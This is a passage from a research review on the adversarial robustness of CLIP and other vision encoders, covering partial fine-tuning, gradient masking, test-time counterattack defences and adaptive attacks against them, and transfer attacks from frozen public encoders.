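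Siddiqui and Breuel found evidence of this in the networks' activations. Attacked images produced unusual low-level features after the first block of a ResNet-50, and after the fourth block their features barely overlapped with those of clean images. The later layers therefore received inputs unlike those from clean images, and retraining these layers didn't lead to consistent classification.

The early layers weren't always enough. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the middle modules also mattered a lot. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because the early modules contain too few of the network's parameters for such a large task.

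### Position and parameter count

Convolutional networks help to separate the two explanations, position and parameter count, because their early layers have far fewer parameters than their late ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the benefit of adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers. These layers contain at most about 0.4 million of the network's 11 million parameters, yet retraining them was more effective than retraining the much larger late modules. This favours position, although the ImageNet result suggests that a method also needs enough parameters in the right place.

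Wang and colleagues, who developed PMG-AFT, attribute the lower accuracy of visual prompts for CLIP to the prompts' small number of trainable parameters. That doesn't fit their own results on TinyImageNet, the training dataset, where PMG-AFT's loss made visual prompts more robust than full fine-tuning. The small number of parameters may still have limited how well the prompts worked on other datasets.

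Hua and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10, where a linear probe on ordinary CLIP added no robustness, but training only the encoder's biases added some. However, LoRA, adapters and bias-only training all change the encoder from its first block to its last, so we can't tell from them which blocks matter.

There appears to be no published test that adversarially trains the first and last blocks of CLIP separately. Such a test would be easy to design because all the blocks of a Vision Transformer are the same size. With rank-2 LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix in ViT-B/16's image encoder, the first four blocks and the last four would each have 110,592 trainable parameters, so any difference in robustness would come from the blocks' position.

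### What this means for partial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the last four blocks gave some of the best results on clean images, but it is probably a poor way to make ordinary CLIP robust, because an attacker could still exploit the first eight blocks, which would remain unchanged. The last four might repair some of the damage, since they receive all 197 tokens, while a linear probe receives only one image vector.

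Partial fine-tuning looks more promising if the encoder is already robust. In Siddiqui and Breuel's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with robust early layers stayed robust when the late layers were retrained on clean images. If CLIP behaves similarly, fine-tuning only the last blocks of FARE could adapt the encoder to a new task while keeping more of its robustness than full fine-tuning. The ImageNet results suggest leaving the middle blocks frozen too.

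## How far can the reported robustness figures be trusted?

Many of the figures are too high, and a better attack can reverse the order of two methods. The clearest case is prompt tuning on a vision transformer other than CLIP. The model's robust accuracy was 87.62% when researchers computed the attack without the learned prompt, and 1.15% when they included it. Defences that alter the image at test time seem to have the same problem. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) attacked one such defence for CLIP using knowledge of how it works, and its average accuracy on six datasets fell from about 16% to 1%.

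### Gradient masking

PGD uses a model's gradients to search for a small change to an image that causes an error. Gradient masking occurs when such changes exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. The attack then fails, and the model looks more robust than it is.

For example, take a classifier with two classes. Let $u$ be the size of a change along a fixed pattern of pixels, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1, and suppose the correct class leads by $m(u)=20{,}000\,(0.01-u)$. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

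$$\frac{dL}{du} = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(u)}}$$

On the original image, $u=0$ and the lead is 200. Then $1-p$ is about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero and the gradient is zero too. PGD steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, so it doesn't move. Yet a budget of 4/255 allows $u$ to reach 0.0157, where the lead is about −114 and the label is wrong.

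Dividing both scores by 1,000 fixes the attack without changing any label. The lead on the original image becomes 0.2, the gradient becomes about 9, and PGD moves in the right direction. The CW attack works without rescaling because it uses the lead directly, and the lead's gradient doesn't vanish.

A saturated output is only one cause of unreliable gradients. Random steps in a defence can make the gradient differ from one run to the next, and some defences produce incorrect gradients. An adaptive attack works around the particular cause, for instance by averaging the gradient over many runs if the defence is random.

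Some results show that an attack is unsound. True robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation budget, and it can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. It is also suspicious if a single-step attack lowers accuracy more than a ten-step attack with the same budget.

### Prompts that only looked robust

*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) combined existing defences with prompt tuning on a ViT-B. The prompt tuning either added learned tokens only at the input, or added them at every layer and also trained the patch embedding. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM is a single-step attack.

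| Training | Clean (%) | PGD without the prompt (%) | FGSM without the prompt (%) | PGD with the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, tokens at the input | 93.21 | 87.62 | 78.92 | 1.15 |
| Adversarial training, tokens at every layer | 94.84 | 90.30 | 82.49 | 3.04 |
| TRADES, tokens at the input | 89.79 | 84.87 | 79.65 | 1.01 |
| TRADES, tokens at every layer | 92.64 | 89.65 | 85.93 | 3.17 |

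Adding a prompt to a frozen transformer changes the function it computes, and therefore its gradients. In these experiments, the usual attack used the gradients of the model without its prompt, both in training and in the first test. The prompts learned to correct the errors that this attack caused. An attacker who targets the model with its prompt can look for errors that the training never covered.

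Ten steps of ordinary PGD found the errors as soon as the attack included the prompt, so the complete model had useful gradients all along. Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient masking, but that label therefore doesn't quite fit. They point out that FGSM beat PGD in every row, which may be because a ten-step attack fits the details of the model it was computed on and so transfers less well to another.

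RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and no gradients, led to the same conclusion. It cut the accuracy of models with tokens at every layer to 5.06% for adversarial training and 11.71% for TRADES.

### Including the prompt in training

Eskandar and colleagues' own defence, ADAPT (unrelated to Chen and colleagues' CLIP method of the same name), includes the current prompt whenever it computes an attack. Its loss adds a term for attacked images to the usual loss on clean ones. The added term is cross-entropy in one version and the KL divergence between the predictions for clean and attacked images in the other.

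| Method on CIFAR-10 | Trainable parameters | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 0.82 million | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 |
| ADAPT, KL | 0.82 million | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 |
| Adversarial training, full fine-tuning | 86 million | 82.42 | 53.41 | 34.77 |
| TRADES, full fine-tuning | 86 million | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% was measured with PGD, and it falls to roughly half that under AutoAttack. ADAPT is still much more robust than prompts trained with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, which scored 1.70% and 4.20% under AutoAttack with tokens at every layer. Its advantage over MART, a variant of TRADES that puts more weight on misclassified images, is less clear. Also with tokens at every layer, MART scored 15.25% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and it beat both versions of ADAPT on CIFAR-100 and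 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But MART's clean accuracy was much lower on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best fully fine-tuned model is about 17 points more robust under AutoAttack than the best version of ADAPT.

The position of the learned tokens mattered as well as their number. With 96 tokens in total, robust accuracy under PGD was 18.34% when all entered at the first layer and 25.17% when each of the 12 layers received eight. Training the patch embedding helped even more. With tokens only at the input, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.24% to 29.44%, although it also added most of the trainable parameters. This gain is consistent with the evidence that early layers matter, but it was measured only with PGD.

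### How the settings change a ranking

What the attacker knows can change which adaptation method appears more robust. In tests by Eskandar and colleagues, adversarially trained prompts scored 90.30% when the attack was computed without the prompt, far above the 53.41% of full fine-tuning, but only 3.04% when the attack included it. Smaller errors of this kind also occur with CLIP, where APT's robust accuracy was more than ten points higher when the attack used the wrong text prompt.

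The choice of attack can also change which method ranks higher. The KL version of ADAPT beats the cross-entropy version under PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack. The same happened on Imagenette, where the KL version scored 37.61% to the cross-entropy version's 31.34% under PGD, but 10.96% to 13.81% under AutoAttack.

The ranking of methods can also change with the attack budget. In Hua and colleagues' tests on Stanford Dogs, an adversarial linear probe on a robust encoder ranked first of six methods under AutoAttack at 4/255, but second to last at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues found that an encoder trained with PMG-AFT beat their test-time defence at 1/255, by 40.66% to 28.75%. At 4/255 their defence did better, by 28.51% to 15.59%, even against a PMG-AFT encoder trained at the larger budget.

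The last comparison is somewhat suspect because the defence performed almost as well when the attack budget quadrupled. Xing and colleagues did give the defence more computation at 4/255, but they also used an attack that wasn't designed to account for it. With such an attack, a larger budget strengthens the attack on undefended CLIP but may not strengthen it against the defended model.

The table lists the settings of the main studies. "Ordinary" means the starting encoder had no adversarial training. The last three rows cover defences applied at test time.

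| Study | Model | Starting encoder | Test budget | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | ViT-Base, not CLIP | Ordinary | 1/255 | PGD, 15 steps |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues (PMG-AFT) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps; some AutoAttack |
| Cui and colleagues (TRAG) | CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 1/255 to 4/255 | Two attacks from AutoAttack |
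| Hua and colleagues (RoLI) | ViT-B/16, including CLIP; Swin | Ordinary and robust | 4/255 and 8/255 | PGD, 10 steps; AutoAttack for Swin |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | ViT-B/16, including CLIP; Swin | Ordinary and robust | 4/255 and 8/255 | Mostly PGD with automatic step sizes |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues (AdvPT) | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 16/255 | PGD, 40 steps; attacker doesn't know the prompt |
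| Li, Guan and colleagues (APT) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Robust (TeCoA) | 1/255 and 4/255 | PGD, 100 steps; AutoAttack |
| *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning* (AdvCLIP-LoRA) | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 2/255 for PGD, 10/255 for FGSM | PGD, 20 steps; FGSM |
| Xing and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 1/255 and 4/255 | PGD and CW, 10 steps; attacker doesn't know the defence |
| Jiang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | PGD, CW and AutoAttack, none designed for the defence |
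| Su and Balogh | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps; attacks designed for the defence |

No two of the eight adaptation studies match on all four settings. Such a table also leaves out details that can affect the results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got very different results for the original CLIP than Xing and colleagues did, using nominally the same PGD attack.

### Test-time counterattacks

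A test-time defence is harder to evaluate than a fine-tuned model, because it runs its own computation on every image before classifying it. Xing and colleagues' method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), leaves CLIP's weights alone and changes the incoming image $x'$:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the image vector moves.
2. If it moves by at least 20% of its length, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
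3. Otherwise, use a few steps of PGD to push the vector as far as possible from where it started, then classify the result.

The third step approximates this maximum:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}(x')=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \big\|f(x'+\delta)-f(x')\big\|$$

The method relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. They found that small random noise moves the vector of an attacked image unusually little, so a small movement suggests an attack. The counterattack then moves the vector out of the region where the attacker put it. But the defender doesn't know the correct label, so the vector may not move towards the right class.

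TTC averaged 39.17% robust accuracy over 16 datasets at 1/255 and 20.63% at 4/255. The second figure required five counterattack steps instead of two, which lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 34.00%, from 59.69% for the original CLIP. Su and Balogh measured about 21 seconds per 1,000 images for CLIP with TTC and 4 seconds without it.

Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC searches too narrow a range of counterattacks. Their variant, Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC), adds a random direction to each step:

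$$d = g+\lambda\,r_\perp$$

Here $g$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $r_\perp$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $g$. $\lambda$ worked best at 0.05, which makes the random part a twentieth as long as the gradient. DOC also carries over part of each step's direction to the next, and replaces the 20% threshold with a gradual weighting based on several noisy copies of the image. The paper's text wrongly describes a stable vector as a sign of a clean image, but its formula gives stable vectors the strongest counterattack, in line with TTC.

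On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, DOC scored 38.14% under PGD and TTC scored 30.25% in Jiang and colleagues' rerun. Over 16 datasets, DOC averaged 31.02% and TTC 21.22%. AutoAttack lowered DOC's average to about 26%, but in the same set of runs TTC scored higher under AutoAttack (21.97%) than under PGD (21.43%), which shouldn't happen because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. This is probably because the attacks targeted undefended CLIP, where both succeed almost every time, so neither tested the defence properly.

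### When the attacker knows the defence

Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not what the user does at test time. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks have broken test-time defences for other models, and they outline one for TTC. The attacker looks for a change that still causes an error after the counterattack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta+\delta_{\text{TTC}}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

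It is difficult for an attacker to backpropagate through the whole calculation because $\delta_{\text{TTC}}$ is itself the result of an optimization. Xing and colleagues suggest replacing $\delta_{\text{TTC}}$ with a single gradient step to make this possible, but they give no results for this attack.

Su and Balogh appear to have published the only such test of TTC. They tried two adaptive attacks on it and two more on their own defence, ATAC. The table shows the more successful attack in each case, at 4/255. The averages are calculated from the rows and differ slightly from the paper's.

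| Dataset | TTC, ordinary PGD (%) | TTC, adaptive attack (%) | ATAC, ordinary PGD (%) | ATAC, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06 | 0.83 | 86.27 | 5.83 |
| Caltech-256 | 27.25 | 4.58 | 90.86 | 15.83 |
| OxfordPets | 24.64 | 0.00 | 87.46 | 10.83 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.84 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 4.17 |
| EuroSAT | 13.57 | 0.83 | 66.57 | 6.25 |
| DTD (textures) | 11.40 | 0.42 | 76.06 | 3.33 |
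| Average | 16.5 | 1.1 | 79.7 | 7.7 |

Su and Balogh propose a rival defence, which could bias their results against TTC, but their own defence lost far more points than TTC did. Their adaptive figures are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests a small sample of images, though sampling error can't explain drops this large.

They didn't test CIFAR-10, so no published result directly refutes the 30.25%. The figure would probably have fallen sharply if they had, given that TTC lost more than nine tenths of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on DOC. Its random directions might slow such an attack, but the attacker could average over them, and the defence still relies on moving the vector away from its starting point. The 38.14% is therefore best read as accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

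The same caution applies when TTC is combined with robust encoders. Of the three encoders that Xing and colleagues trained at 1/255, FARE was the least robust alone, at 20.00%, but the most robust with TTC, at 33.85%. This change in ranking may also depend on the attacker not knowing about TTC.

### Accuracy that is too high to be true

ATAC's results before the adaptive attack show how misleading an ordinary PGD test can be. The method flips and rotates the image to get five altered copies, and measures how the image vector differs from each copy's. If the differences point in similar directions, it assumes an attack and moves the vector towards the copies. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which is probably a slip.)

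On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, ATAC labelled 91.80% of attacked images correctly but only 79.39% of clean ones. Su and Balogh recognised that accuracy shouldn't be higher on attacked images. They suspected that PGD reveals the correct class, because it pushes the vector away from that class and the defence can estimate the direction and reverse it.

Their tests support this explanation. Over six datasets, ATAC averaged 81.36% under ordinary PGD but 35.44% when the attack pushed images towards a chosen wrong label rather than just away from the right one. The targeted attack required no knowledge of ATAC. When they raised the budget of ordinary PGD to 127.5/255, ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.25%. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can truly score above 10% on ten equally common classes.

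Later comparisons haven't settled which test-time defence is best. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), TTC scores 18.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, while Anti-adversary, an older defence that reinforces the model's current prediction, scores 78.5%. Xing and colleagues found TTC well ahead of Anti-adversary at both 1/255 and 4/255. The undefended model's clean accuracy is 93.4% in the newer comparison and 85.1% in theirs, so the encoder or the image processing must have differed. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends TTC with "adaptive counterattacks" guided by several views of the image. Here "adaptive" describes the defence and doesn't imply that it was tested against an adaptive attack.

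### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison has to start every adaptation method from the same encoder. APT and AdvCLIP-LoRA started from different encoders, so a difference between their scores could come from the method or the encoder. Running every method on both an ordinary and a robust encoder would be better still, since Hua and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depends on the starting encoder.

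All the methods also need to be trained on the same labelled images and classes. Changing only the number of training images can change whether a learned prompt or a linear probe ranks higher. If users may add classes later, the test should include classes that none of the methods were trained on.

Researchers can easily overlook whether they tuned each method equally. Ngnawé and colleagues' gradual training budget improved one CLIP model by more than the gap between most methods. Researchers should give each method the same number of trials to choose its learning rate, schedule and starting head, and judge those trials on attacked validation images. They should also repeat the final runs so that readers can tell a real difference from chance.

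The methods compared should also be trained with the same perturbation budget, and tested at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 at least. Testing at a single budget can favour a method trained at that budget, or leave every method with robust accuracy near zero.

Finally, researchers must compute a new attack for each adapted model, and it must account for everything that affects the prediction, including the learned head, text and image prompts, and any processing at test time, such as prompts fitted to each image. AutoAttack is a good default for a fixed model, but a defence with random steps or its own optimization needs an attack designed for it. A simple check is to raise the perturbation budget to half the brightness range. If accuracy doesn't fall to the level of random guessing, the attack is failing.

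## Does a frozen public encoder help an attacker who cannot see the adapted model?

Yes, because an attacker can download the public encoder, prepare adversarial examples on it, and use them against a private model built on the same encoder. Keeping a linear probe or text prompt secret offers little protection.

Full fine-tuning sometimes weakens these transfer attacks a great deal, but the evidence conflicts, and neither of the two comparisons described here used CLIP. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found that fully fine-tuned models still labelled 88% of attacked images correctly on average, compared with 13% for models adapted with LoRA. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) used larger perturbations and found accuracies of about 7% with full fine-tuning and 5% with LoRA.

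### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually measure robustness against an attacker who has the complete adapted model. In this section, the attacker has the public encoder but not the learned head, the prompt or any weights that changed during adaptation, and may not know the task.

Studies differ in whether the attacker has the user's images as well as the public encoder. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) assumes no access to the images, so the attacker has to find one perturbation that works on nearly any image. Zheng and colleagues' attacker has the image and can fit the perturbation to it, which makes the attack stronger.

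The attacker also has to know which encoder the user started from, but this may be easy to guess. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that a few CLIP models were far more popular than the rest on Hugging Face, a public model library. If the model runs inside a phone app, the attacker may be able to identify the encoder from the app, as in *Smart App Attack* (2022).

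### Why a private head gives little protection

With a linear probe or a learned text prompt, the private model computes the same image vector $f(x)$ as the public copy. A perturbation that changes the vector on the attacker's computer therefore changes it in the same way in the private model. The private head only determines which label the new vector gets. The attacker can't aim at a particular class boundary, but a large enough change will probably cross one.

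Pulfer and colleagues trained a classification head on DINOv2, an encoder that learned from unlabelled images, and compared attacks with and without knowledge of the head. An attack that used the head lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0%, and an attack on the encoder's patch tokens alone lowered it to 0.1%. An attack designed for a segmentation task was less effective than the one that ignored the head, leaving classification accuracy at 40.6%.

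CLIP did no better against an attack on its image encoder that made no use of the text encoder. The attack cut its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 55.95% to 0.03%. So the accuracy CLIP kept in the AdvPT paper, where the attack also ignored the class vectors, seems to be due to a weak attack rather than to hiding the head.

A private prompt can help against an attacker who guesses the wrong one, as it did in tests of APT. But an attacker can target the image vector alone, which requires no prompt.

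### One patch for many tasks

In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a more limited attacker, who has the public CLIP model but no images from the user's task. The user freezes CLIP and trains only a layer on top. The attacker places the same small patch in the corner of every image. Because the patch is visible, its size isn't comparable with the budgets used elsewhere.

The patch lowered accuracy by an average of about 60 points across five CLIP image encoders and eight classification datasets, as calculated from the paper's figures. The drop varied widely: with ViT-B/16 on STL-10, for example, it was 95.6 points when the attacker prepared the patch on one set of images, but only 20.9 points with another.

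Zhou and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the user's side. For image-to-text retrieval with ViT-B/16, the patch lowered the retrieval score by an average of 67 points without this defence and 69 points with it, as one would expect if the weakness is in the frozen encoder. They didn't test fine-tuned encoders because they assumed most users would have no reason to retrain CLIP.

Other papers also report attacks that need little knowledge of the target model. Inkawhich and colleagues report that their attacks transfer between zero-shot classification, linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and even from CLIP to DINOv2. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations made on CLIP that transfer across datasets, domains, models and tasks.

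### How much the encoder has to change

Fine-tuning the encoder changes its gradients, so a perturbation that suits the public copy may suit the private model less well. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by the full budget, in the direction given by the public model's gradient. The change raises the private model's loss only where the two gradients have the same sign. If the signs agree for a fraction $q$ of the values, and all the gradients are about the same size, then:

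$$\Delta L_{\text{transfer}} \approx (2q-1)\,\Delta L_{\text{full knowledge}}$$

Fine-tuning can remove most of a transferred attack's effect and still leave the model vulnerable. If fine-tuning reduces the agreement to 55%, the transferred perturbation has a tenth of the effect of a full-knowledge attack with the same budget. At a budget of 10/255, that equals the effect of a full-knowledge attack at 1/255, which is enough to fool ordinary CLIP on nearly every image in most datasets.

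### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet by training a linear head on the frozen encoder, by LoRA, or by full fine-tuning. They prepared the attacks on the original encoders and tested the adapted models on Imagenette. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Encoder | Attack uses | Frozen encoder (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
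| DINOv2 | Encoder only | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | Encoder only | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Encoder only | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Encoder and original head | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Encoder and original head | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Encoder and original head | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA adds at most about ten points over the frozen encoder, while full fine-tuning adds at least 70. From these results alone, full fine-tuning would seem to defend effectively against transfer attacks.

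Zheng and colleagues found much smaller differences. They adapted three ViT-Base encoders to ten datasets with full fine-tuning, LoRA or AdaptFormer, a type of adapter. The table shows average accuracy under three attacks at 10/255, calculated from the paper's attack success rates, which count every misclassified image as a success.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
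| Zheng and colleagues' attack, fitted to each image | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| NRDM, an older attack fitted to each image | 17.5 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Ban and Dong's universal perturbation | 49.3 | 36.8 | 33.5 |

Full fine-tuning has the highest accuracy in every row, but against the strongest attack its lead is only about two points. Almost all of that lead comes from DINO, one of the three encoders. With DINO on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, full fine-tuning kept 62.9% accuracy, LoRA 22.0% and AdaptFormer 9.7%. On Stanford Cars, none of the three methods kept more than 3%.

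Perturbation size probably explains part of the disagreement between the two papers. Pulfer and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change to about 2.6 brightness levels, while Zheng and colleagues allowed each value to change by up to ten. By the calculation above, a perturbation of 2.6 levels matches a full-knowledge attack at 1/255 if the gradient signs agree for about 70% of the values. With ten levels, 55% is enough.

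The training data may matter too. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, which probably changed the encoders more than Zheng and colleagues' smaller datasets did. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) supports this explanation. Its attack still worked after users fine-tuned the encoder on STL-10, and the paper attributes this to how little the encoder's weights changed.

### Early layers carry the attack over

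The choice of attack also affects how much protection fine-tuning appears to give. Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changed the weights of the early layers least, so they designed their attack to disrupt those layers.

With a ResNet-101, an ordinary universal perturbation caused errors on 88% of ImageNet images before fine-tuning, but on an average of only 44% of images across models fine-tuned for ten other tasks. The early-layer attack caused errors on 37% of ImageNet images and 67% of images on the fine-tuned models. Testing only the ordinary attack would have made fine-tuning look much more protective than it was.

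Fine-tuning only CLIP's last four blocks should therefore do little against transfer attacks, since the attacker still has an exact copy of the first eight. LoRA changes the early layers, but the results above suggest that it usually doesn't change them enough.

Ban and Dong also attacked fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP's ResNet-50. Their best attack caused errors on 93.6% of images, averaged over ten datasets, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. This suggests that full fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect CLIP from large perturbations. The exact figure is less certain, because eight of the 11 attacks they compared have the same success rate on CIFAR-100, which may be a copying error. They also didn't compare full fine-tuning with LoRA, a linear probe or a learned prompt.

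More fine-tuning doesn't always improve protection either. In one of Ban and Dong's tests on STL-10, the model had 95.4% clean accuracy and 55.0% accuracy under attack after five passes through the training data. After 19 passes, clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%. This suggests that protection depends on more than how far the weights have moved. One possible reason for the drop is that later training adds non-robust features, as Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggested for full-knowledge attacks.

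Even when fine-tuning reduces transfer, the private model has more in common with the public one than an unrelated model would. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that attacks on convolutional networks transferred better from a source model to its fine-tuned version than between two independently trained networks.

### Resisting transfer is different from being robust

A model that resists transferred perturbations may still be easy to attack directly. Full fine-tuning on clean images makes a model different from the public copy, but doesn't make it less sensitive to small changes to the image. If the attacker later obtains the private weights, for example from an app, the protection disappears.

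Transfer attacks and full-knowledge attacks can rank adaptation methods differently. When Zheng and colleagues started from an adversarially trained encoder, the success rate of transfer attacks was almost ten percentage points higher against LoRA than against full fine-tuning. In Hua and colleagues' full-knowledge attacks on a robust encoder adapted to CIFAR-10, LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning. The models and attacks differed between the studies, but the reversal makes sense because LoRA preserves more of the robust encoder, including any weaknesses the attacker can find in the public copy.

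Training on transferred attacks has a similar limitation. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 with attacks prepared on the public encoder, and the models then labelled 88% to 95% of images correctly under the same type of attack. The paper doesn't report a full-knowledge attack on these models, the kind of test that revealed the prompts' weakness in Eskandar and colleagues' study.

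### Can sharing an encoder help the defender?

If every user keeps the same encoder frozen, they all inherit its weaknesses, but making that encoder robust would protect all of them. A transfer attacker can't do better than the best full-knowledge attack within the same budget. The accuracy a model keeps under strong full-knowledge attacks is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy its user can expect when the attacker has only the public encoder.

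The evidence that adversarially trained encoders make transfer attacks less successful is encouraging but incomplete. With a robust encoder, Zheng and colleagues' transfer attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% after LoRA. Their strongest attack had averaged more than 90% with ordinary encoders. The robust encoder also had a different architecture, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement.

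Ban and Dong got a less favourable result with a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled images. After ordinary fine-tuning, their attack caused errors on 77.8% of images if the pretraining was ordinary and 68.9% if it was adversarial. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the error rate to about 30% with either kind of pretraining. A shared robust encoder is therefore more useful to people who keep it frozen or continue adversarial training than to people who fine-tune it on clean images.

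Sharing a robust encoder also concentrates the risk, because anyone who finds a better attack on a popular one can use it against every model that keeps that encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to produce one encoder that stays robust across many tasks without losing clean accuracy. Its threat model covers attacks prepared on the original public encoder. If users share the robust version, attackers can download that too, so a sound test must prepare its attacks on the robust encoder.
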